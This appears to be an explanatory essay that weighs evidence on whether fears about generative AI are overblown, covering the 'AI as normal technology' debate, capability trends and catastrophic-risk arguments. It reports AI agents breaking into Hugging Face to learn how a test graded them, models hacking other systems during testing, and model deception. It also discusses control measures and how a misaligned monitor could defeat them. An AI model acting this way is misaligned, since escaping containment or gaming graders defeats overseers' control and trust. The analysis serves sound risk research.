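# Are fears about generative AI overblown? The evidence on near-term and catastrophic harms

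## How to judge whether a fear is overblown

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images, audio or video. They include the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and behind agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have warned that generative AI could lead to fake videos that swing elections, mass unemployment, engineered pandemics and machines that nobody can switch off. Some researchers and commentators think these warnings are exaggerated, while others think governments and companies do not take them seriously enough.

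The dispute flared up again in September 2026. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press explainer (Veiga, 2026), traced the revival to people inside the industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had just warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not give more time to safeguards. Veiga sorts the doomsday scenarios into two kinds: an AI that improves itself until it controls people, and a rogue state or criminal group that uses AI as a weapon. Veiga writes that "No one knows" how reasonable such fears are. Experts do not agree on how soon any of these scenarios might arrive or how likely they are.

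That seems fair for the catastrophic fears, but it is too pessimistic for the more ordinary ones, because several of them have had years to come true.

### The two documents of 2023

Veiga dates worries about machines taking over to 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans. The current public debate took shape in the spring of 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100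 or so to sign. The total later passed 30,000, but the laboratories did not pause.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Meta's leaders did not sign, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among those who did, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

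The two texts cover different fears. The pause letter contains four questions, about propaganda flooding the media, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and loss of control of civilization. A reader could worry a lot about propaganda and not at all about nonhuman minds, but could only sign the letter as a whole. The Statement is only about extinction, although Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said at its launch that the world had to deal with immediate harms as well.

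### Near-term, catastrophic, existential

Near-term harm is harm that is already occurring or could follow from systems in use today, such as fraud or sexual deepfakes. (A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not.) Catastrophic harm is harm on a very large scale. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold, and one might set it at a thousand deaths and another at a tenth of humanity, so readers need to know which threshold is being used to interpret a percentage chance of "catastrophe". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power over the future.

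A harm can be both near-term and catastrophic, because "near-term" describes when it happens and "catastrophic" describes how large it is. A pandemic that somebody started next year with a chatbot's help would be both. It would be existential only if humanity never recovered. Public debate tends to treat near-term and catastrophic harms as the concerns of rival camps, which makes such cases easy to overlook.

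### The four parts of a fear

A fully stated fear is a claim about what would happen, how likely it is, how bad it would be, and how soon it would happen. People can exaggerate any one of these while getting the others right.

The pause letter's question about jobs is a good example. It specifies an event, automation, and a size, "all the jobs", but no probability or date. One critic might accept that AI will replace some workers but find "all" absurd. Another might think AI could replace all workers in some distant decade, but see that as no reason to stop training models in 2023. Both would call the fear overblown, even though they would disagree about almost everything that matters for policy.

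The Statement on AI Risk specifies an event and its size, but again no likelihood or date. This presumably helped it collect signatures, since people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both sign. It also means that a critic cannot refute the statement merely by showing that extinction is improbable. The signatories asked for the risk to be made a priority, and even a small chance of a large enough loss can deserve that. The critic has to argue that the chance is too small to deserve priority, or that the proposed remedies would not reduce it.

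Complete claims are rarer. Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic researchers whose resignations fed the September 2026 debate, supplied all four parts by putting the chance of human extinction within the next decade at 10%. Amodei's warning has an event and a window, roughly March to September 2027, but "might be able to" describes what agents could do, not what they will do. The warning also depends on whether companies spend more time on safeguards. If they do and the internet survives, the outcome alone will not show whether the safeguards worked or the danger was never there. People still argue about whether the alarm over the millennium bug was justified for the same reason, since engineers spent years repairing old software and little broke on 1 January 2000.

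### The harm that AI adds

AI can be involved in a harm without causing it. The relevant measure is therefore AI's marginal effect, which is the harm that occurs with AI minus the harm that would have occurred without it.

Suppose telephone fraudsters in a town defrauded 100 people last year, before they had AI tools. This year they defrauded 110, using a cloned voice in 60 of those cases. A newspaper could truthfully report 60 AI frauds, but if nothing else in the town changed, AI added only 10 victims, and the other 50 would have been defrauded without it. Counting all 60 as harm caused by AI overstates its effect sixfold. It would also be wrong to dismiss the fear because telephone fraud predates AI, since that ignores the 10 additional victims.

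Nobody can observe the town without AI, so researchers have to estimate what it would be like from earlier years or from places where the tools arrived late. They also have to choose what to compare with. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a scientific assessment that governments launched at a 2023 summit, defines "marginal risk" as what a model's release adds beyond existing models and other technologies. This definition is sensible for a decision about one release but bad for judging the technology as a whole, because every developer can honestly find that its new model adds very little to the last one while the total keeps climbing. Ten releases that each raise some harm by 3% together raise it by about 34%.

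Counts of reported incidents are an unreliable measure of harm. Bengio and colleagues chart a large rise since 2021 in the monthly number of reported incidents involving AI-generated content, using a database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That rise could come from more harm or from more journalists looking for it. The count can also miss harm, since victims of fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment.

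### What a quiet record proves

Sceptics often point out that the predicted disasters have not happened. The more often a disaster should have happened by now if the fear were right, the more its absence counts against the fear.

If a catastrophe has the same probability, p, every year, the chance of four years without one is (1 − p)⁴. Statisticians commonly rule out a value of p, at the 95% level, when it would give the observed record a chance of less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)⁴ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.53. Four quiet years, roughly the time since ChatGPT came out, therefore rule out only yearly probabilities above about 53%, and hardly anyone was predicting a yearly probability that high.

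| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Chance of four quiet years | Quiet years needed to rule it out at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5 |
| 25% | 32% | 11 |
| 10% | 66% | 29 |
| 1% | 96% | 299 |

Even someone who believes the yearly risk is as high as 10% should expect four calm years about two times in three. After four such years, opinion should therefore shift only slightly towards the sceptics. Someone who in 2022 thought 10% and 1% equally plausible should by now put about 41% on the higher figure and 59% on the lower.

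Fears about frequent harms are easier to test. Elections, for example, happen often enough that a wrong prediction about them can be disproved quickly and publicly. Suppose AI had a 10% chance of deciding any given election, independent of the others. The chance that it would decide none of 100 elections is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. A clean record over 100 elections would therefore rule out that 10% rate, along with any other rate above about 3% per election.

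This calculation depends heavily on the elections being independent. Campaigns in different countries use the same tools on the same platforms, so whatever kept AI from deciding one election may have kept it from deciding many. If the 100 elections carried only as much information as ten independent ones, a 10% chance of AI deciding each election would still leave a 35% chance of a clean record, so the record wouldn't rule out that fear. Someone also has to be able to tell when AI has decided an election, which is harder than noticing a catastrophe because a few thousand changed votes are easy to miss.

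All of this assumes that the danger stays constant. Suppose instead that the yearly risk starts at 1% and doubles every year. The chance of four quiet years would be about 86%, yet the risk would be 16% in the fifth year and 32% in the sixth. The average of the first four years would badly understate the later risk. The doubling is hypothetical, but models have become much more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2019 models could complete, half the time, software tasks that would take a skilled person a few seconds. By 2025 they could do the same with tasks of about two and a half hours, and newer models have gone well beyond that. Greater capability need not mean greater danger, since defenders get better tools too, but the safety record of models from 2023 is a poor guide to the risks from models in 2027.

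### Evidence other than the record

For rare harms, then, people need evidence beyond the record of past harms. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence-based policy has never relied on observed harms alone. They also count modelling, simulation, comparison with historical cases, and adversarial testing, in which experts attack a system to see what it can be made to do. Simply waiting for clear evidence is risky because it may arrive too late to use, according to the scientific panel on AI convened by the UN (2026). Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and add that governments that move early may entrench rules that do not work.

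The trouble with this argument is that it would apply equally well to an imaginary danger. If the absence of disaster cannot count against a fear, some other evidence must. It seems reasonable to ask people who hold the fear what signs should appear before any disaster if they are right. Two such signs would be models that help untrained people through difficult laboratory work and models that evade the software monitoring them. If tests keep failing to find these signs, the estimate of the risk should come down.

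The fears differ widely by that standard. Bengio and colleagues group them by cause into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from wide adoption, but the strength of the evidence does not match those categories. They describe it as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity. Criminals use generated content for scams, blackmail and nonconsensual sexual imagery, and both criminal groups and state-linked hackers use AI in their operations. "Robust" here means that the harms certainly exist, but their size is much less certain. Bengio and colleagues also find that systematic data on how common and severe these crimes are remain limited, and that nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. So even for the best-documented harms, the marginal effect is mostly a matter of estimate.

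For other fears the evidence is growing but unclear, and much of it comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. In experiments, AI-written text can be as persuasive as human writing. Bengio and colleagues found that real-world manipulation was documented but not widespread. They saw no effect on total employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. On biological weapons, several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices, and it is still hard to judge how much the need for materials holds novices back. The evidence was thinnest for loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reported early signs from tests and called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

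This sorting goes out of date quickly. When the assessment was launched in February 2026, Bengio, its chair, told Transformer that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The assessment's evidence stops before December 2025, when the authors judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. Veiga recounts that in July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, although some observers noted that people had switched off some of the guardrails beforehand.

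## The case that AI is an ordinary technology with manageable dangers

Someone could accept all of this uncertainty and still think the alarm is misplaced. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his regular co-author Sayash Kapoor made the fullest argument for that position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They call it "normal" because they think people can stay in control of it, as they have with other powerful tools, without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

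Two weeks before the essay appeared in April 2025, a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human at almost everything. Readers have treated the two texts as opposites since. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, disputes six of its theses.

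Some of the essay's admirers misread it too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that they did not expect AI's effects to be mild or predictable. The delusions that some chatbot users developed had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. Narayanan and Kapoor also did not expect progress to stall. They found it strange that interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because they argue that AI's effects will come slowly even if its capabilities keep advancing fast. For the same reason, they wrote, a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against their argument.

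That protects the thesis from a lot of evidence. If no new model can count against it, some other evidence must be able to, and the obvious place to look is how models come to have effects.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path from invention to widespread use into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the product's wider spread, which may require new workflows, new kinds of company and new laws. Benefits and harms come mainly in the later stages, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden increase in either.

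Something slows each stage. Inventors tend to crowd around popular ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of the past decade. Product developers have to learn from the real world, where mistakes can lose money or kill people. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took over two decades because nobody could safely put poorly performing cars on the road for millions of miles. AI agents have the same problem, since they can do a task impressively and still fail too often for anyone to rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor have since co-written a proposal to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

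Adopters have their own reasons for caution. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was little help to doctors who had not yet noticed the sepsis. Adoption can be slower still when organizations have to change how they work. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

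Speeding up one stage shortens the whole process less than it might seem, because the other stages still take time. Suppose a technology takes one year to invent, two to turn into products and seven to spread. If AI made invention ten times faster, the total would fall only from ten years to 9.1. If it also made the other two stages four times faster, the total would fall to about two years and four months. Much of the dispute is about whether AI can speed up those later stages.

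The AI Futures Project thinks AI can spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. It argues that they studied the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training to install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot between patients without asking anybody. The group's favourite example of aggressive adoption is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. X briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The group also denies that the slow progress of self-driving cars reveals a general limit on AI. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group thinks the obstacle is how much data current AI needs, which could improve.

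The AI Futures Project's scenario mainly needs AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. An AI company can use AI to speed up its own research without persuading outside institutions, such as hospitals, to adopt it. The project argues that a company with superintelligence could then use it to remove other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI are external, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. That is surely true of drug trials, which take as long as the patients take to respond, but it is less obviously true of delays caused by officials.

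### Adoption so far

Both sides support their case with surveys, mostly from 2023 to 2025.

| Measure | Result | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who used generative AI, August 2024 | 40% | Both |
| Share of US work hours that involved it, August 2024 | 0.5% to 3.5% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Doctors who used ChatGPT for clinical decisions | 76% | AI Futures Project |
| Doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, 2024 | about 12%, up from 11% in 2023 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
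| Legal professionals who used AI | from 19% to 79% in a year | AI Futures Project |
| ChatGPT users who used its "thinking" models on a given day, 2025 | under 1% | Narayanan and Kapoor |

The 12% and 76% figures for doctors come from surveys that asked different questions, so they are weak evidence for either view. The other figures fairly clearly show that the number of people using AI supports the AI Futures Project, while the number of hours they spend using it supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years, while personal computers had reached 20% after three, but computers were expensive and a chatbot can be free.

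A later estimate by the same economists put the share of work hours spent using generative AI at just under 6% in August 2025, which is quick growth from 2024 but still a small share. Narayanan and Kapoor also emphasized that ChatGPT's growth slowed after its first two months, from 100 million users to only 200 million a year later. That slowdown did not last, since OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, from the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), still found the pattern of adoption so ordinary as to be boring.

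AI companies have been quick to adopt AI in their own work. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI help with coding, but it attached "substantial uncertainty" to the figure, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

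Even with those caveats, two of Narayanan and Kapoor's statements now look out of date. In April 2025 they judged AI's impact on real software engineering to be modest. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if researchers achieve this.

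The diffusion thesis has held up well for most of the economy but badly for the one industry that matters most to the AI Futures Project. The narrower question is whether very fast progress inside a few companies can transform the world outside without going through ordinary adoption. A partial test is close, which is unusual in this debate. When the AI Futures Project asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, expects superintelligence in 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. If 2027 does resemble 2025, that will be stronger evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast than against the group's written reply, which allowed two to ten years from 2025 for a self-improvement loop to begin.

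### Intelligence and power

Even if the loop does begin, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence in any sense worth fearing. They think that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is too vague to rank on a single scale. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. In their view, AI is one of those tools, so it should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it is smarter than those people. Narayanan made the case again in October 2026 on *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

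They allow for exceptions such as chess, where speed is decisive and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the computer, but they expect few real tasks to be like that. In many tasks, they argue, chance limits performance and skilled humans are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

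The AI Futures Project answers the point about definitions with a 2017 parody, which "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a human, even though a jumbo jet is, because size, too, is hard to define across species. On forecasting, the group asks why the best humans' current performance should be the ceiling. An observer in 1980 would have wrongly put the limit at the level of professional pundits, and one in 2010 would have wrongly put it at the level of individual superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments.

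Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a fixed ceiling. They argue that better data and tools improve people's forecasts as well as machines', and that computation alone doesn't give the decisive advantage it does in chess. This is reasonable, though comparing AI with "humans plus AI" makes part of the thesis true by definition, since the human team gets credit for every improvement in the machine. The comparison is informative only if the human still contributes. If people who overrule the AI mostly make its answers worse, the task has become like chess.

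Forecasting tournaments can measure whether AI outperforms people at prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models already beat the median member of the public, and has projected that they will match superforecasters around mid-2027. Matching superforecasters would not refute the prediction, but a clear and lasting lead over teams that use the same software would. Persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object that existing experiments test whether people will change an opinion or give up a £20 bonus, which is weak evidence of whether a machine could talk someone into doing something dangerous. An experiment that tested this directly would have trouble getting ethics approval.

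### Control without alignment

Most research on catastrophic risk concentrates on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they propose to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power in the first place.

Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI with methods from older branches of engineering rather than have a human approve every action. Busy humans end up approving everything, or else their company loses business to a rival that skips the step. If an agent pays a company's invoices, for example, the company can let it see only the invoices, let it pay only suppliers on a list, and make every payment reversible for a day. A circuit breaker can halt the agent if the daily total passes a limit, and a simpler program can watch for odd patterns. None of these controls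 requires the agent to have good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the work of controlling AI to make up a growing share of human jobs, and they expect firms to pay for it because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near the human level. In its own scenario, a mediocre control system helps give humanity the time it needs to survive. But it doubts that the controls would work against a much smarter AI. Ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited resources and that the defender's own tools are loyal. Spy agencies cannot assume either, so they worry about disloyal staff as well as outside intruders. Similarly, if the program watching the invoices is itself a misaligned AI, the company cannot rely on it to report another AI's misconduct.

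In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how a test was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that the AI safety community largely saw the incident as a crisis for alignment, and they offer a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. The incident seems to be evidence both for and against treating AI as an ordinary technology. Restricting access is a standard security measure, and a working restriction would have kept the agents off the internet whatever their goals. But OpenAI had expertise, money and strong commercial reasons to contain its agents, and its failure to do so counts against the claim that market forces will lead companies to control their AI. Regular escapes from well-built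 systems that outside experts had already tried and failed to break would be much stronger evidence against the claim that control can work without alignment.

### Accidents, races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to prevent most accidents, because accidents are expensive, and regulators to deal with the rest. They are also not very worried about arms races, in which competitors skimp on safety to get ahead. Steamboat operators and meatpackers once did this, but stopped when regulation made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo outlasted both Cruise and Uber's more reckless unit. They admit that social media went differently, because it is much harder to trace a harm to a news feed than to a car.

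"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries have little reason to race towards unsafe uses of AI, since the accidents would mostly happen at home. It compares AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race, rather than with nuclear weapons. The paper acknowledges that this argument leaves out military AI. The AI Futures Project replies that the military is central to arms races, and that the Pentagon depends on the same companies that serve civilians, having signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them in the summer of 2025. This reply is convincing, because an argument that excludes the military can't offer much reassurance about arms races.

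Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the context to distinguish misuse from legitimate use. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so a model that refuses one will often refuse the other. They would rather rely on defences nearer the victim, such as email filters, secure browsers and, for biological weapons, checks on people who buy dangerous materials. But such defences can take a long time to build. Email defences evolved over decades against mostly petty criminals, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay repeats the complaint that governments massively underinvest in pandemic prevention. If AI gives attackers a new ability before the matching defence exists, refusals by the model may be the only protection for a while, even if they are unreliable.

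Catastrophic misalignment is the danger Narayanan and Kapoor take least seriously. The standard example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to make more of them. In their view, nobody would put such a system in charge of anything important, because systems earn responsibility by behaving well when little is at stake. A robot that robbed a shop when its owner sent it for paperclips would not be trusted with larger tasks.

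This works for stupid systems but not for deceptive ones, which behave well in small matters because they expect to gain responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, including the ability to look inside the model. The main question is therefore whether methods for detecting deception improve faster than models' ability to deceive. Tests can settle that question in a way that historical analogy and armchair argument can't.

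Narayanan and Kapoor also call the risk of misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and further observation could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind when astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Narayanan and Kapoor consider nuclear war a real possibility that further observation can't rule out. The AI Futures Project finds the distinction incoherent, since skilled forecasters have also differed tenfold over the yearly risk of death from nuclear war. It adds that people who called a pandemic too speculative in early 2020 made the same mistake.

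Even if the distinction is sound, it does not justify ignoring the risk. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the danger is zero and a 10% chance that it is 50% should put the overall risk at 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to numbers like these, because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to derive them. But the same is true of the harms they consider more important, such as the erosion of social trust, as the AI Futures Project points out.

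### Resilience or restriction

This argument leads to a policy of resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Narayanan and Kapoor include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and help for defenders who want to use AI. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can have powerful AI through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

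"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build and obtain powerful models, is impractical because many organisations already know how to build them, costs keep falling, and criminals ignore licences. It also argues that restriction creates its own dangers. If most of the world relies on a few models, one flaw exposes everybody, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that counts on keeping a capability secret is also poorly prepared when it leaks. The paper acknowledges a trade-off, because wide access to AI would make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever arrived.

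The AI Futures Project disputes that dispersal makes governments more adaptable. It argues that a state could suddenly tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also denies wanting to ban open models while leaving companies alone. It argues that people should start preparing now even if the crisis is decades away, much as they wish earlier generations had started on climate change.

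The two sides agree on many policies, including transparency rules, incident reports, whistleblower protection and international cooperation. The AI Futures Project describes its opponents as "maybe 75% allies". Their remaining disagreement depends largely on speed. If defenders usually fix a vulnerability within weeks of a frontier model finding it, and comparable open models take a year to appear, openness adds little risk. If the open model arrives before the fix, restricting it gives defenders time they could not get any other way. The answer may well be different for software, which a company can patch overnight, than for biology, where there is no comparable way to protect a population.

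### Marcus and LeCun

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI being bad at anything. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, are sceptical of the technology itself.

Marcus has argued for years that language models learn statistical patterns without a dependable model of the world, so they invent facts and struggle with unfamiliar problems. He published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Models have plainly kept improving since then, contrary to the essay's title, but made-up facts remain a problem, and many newer systems rely on conventional software tools, a kind of hybrid that Marcus had recommended.

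Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, so his present case against extinction does not depend on AI progress stalling. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world, or will be soon. Even if they were, he argues, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence lead to the death of every human, and he has never seen anyone do it well. He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt but finds it unconvincing. He also complains that people who predict a war between machines and humans know nothing about how wars work.

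The usual reply to Marcus is that a chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win without knowing how. The reply has some merit, but it would excuse any prediction of doom from giving details, and the sides in a war, unlike chess players, don't necessarily start with equal forces. Marcus's argument is a good one against confident forecasts of extinction by 2030. It is much weaker against a disaster that kills millions, or a loss of control that leaves people alive but powerless, because neither requires the machines to find everyone.

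Marcus does not think that AI is safe, either. He writes that it is already causing harm, accuses the leading companies of hubris, and agrees that nobody has demonstrated a solution to the core safety problem. He is most concerned about the concentration of power in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which he thinks talk of doom has helped to enrich. Marcus (2026), *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorsed the neuroscientist Anil Seth's criticism of a viral account of the Hugging Face incident for describing the agents as secret civilisations. Seth still thought that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that testing and containment needed massive improvement.

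LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models do not understand the physical world, have no lasting memory, and cannot reason or plan. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a different design, which would learn to predict the consequences of actions and choose among them according to built-in objectives. He thinks extinction is implausible because the wish to dominate evolved in social animals and does not come with intelligence. He expects machines to have the objectives engineers give them, and engineers to make them safer gradually, as they did with jet engines. Like Marcus, he worries about a few companies controlling AI, so he favours open models.

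In lectures in 2023, LeCun also argued mathematically that language models must fail at long tasks. They produce text one token, or word fragment, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, a text of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model can never recover from a mistake. Current systems run the code they write and try again when it fails, which is how they came to complete software tasks that take people hours.

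Another of LeCun's claims looked wrong even sooner. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that no model trained on text alone, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun's scepticism has held up better for performing physical actions, which is harder than describing them. In the debate with Kokotajlo that Patel published in November 2026, the AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, yet only expected AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the following year.

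## The case that catastrophic risk is underrated

Even Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion is high for so drastic an event, but fast progress is only the first step in the argument that people underrate catastrophic risk. The argument is roughly that AI systems become far more capable than today's, and people use them as agents with access to real accounts, computers and laboratories. Developers cannot reliably set the systems' aims or check what those aims are, but competition discourages companies and governments from waiting until developers can. If the systems are capable enough to resist correction, a mistake may be permanent.

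None of these claims is outlandish on its own, but a catastrophe of this kind requires all of them to be true, and the people who make the argument differ a lot in how sure they are of each.

### Four versions of the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most extreme version of this case. They argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. They think training produces a system nobody designed in detail, that its aims will turn out strange, and that almost any strange aim is easier to achieve with the resources humans need to live. They want an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

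In December 2024, Hinton estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years. Bengio thinks the danger comes mainly from AI agents. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build an AI that predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own, and that could act as a check on other developers' agents.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to work at least ten times as fast as everyone else. A sensible national security adviser would want to know what these people intended, who might hire them, and how they would affect the economy even if they were peaceful. Amodei thinks AI with these abilities could be one or two years away, but that it could also take considerably longer.

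Amodei also rejects much of the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares's side. He thinks the pessimists have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. They picture a machine that pursues a single narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a mix of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. He worries instead that training produces many odd behaviours, that some of them will be coherent and persistent, and that some of those will be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is inside a video game and has to defeat the other players. Amodei calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability", but thinks the odds are good if people act decisively.

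Refuting Yudkowsky and Soares therefore does not answer Amodei, who already agrees with much of the criticism of their argument. The proposed remedies also differ. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop AI capabilities from growing, Bengio would build systems that are not agents, and Amodei would keep building agents while working to shape their aims and supporting limited regulation.

### How fast capabilities are growing

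The first link has the best evidence. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, timed experts on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

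Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, models would complete 270-hour tasks, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, by November 2027.

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that he could not test and that could affect the doubling time too.

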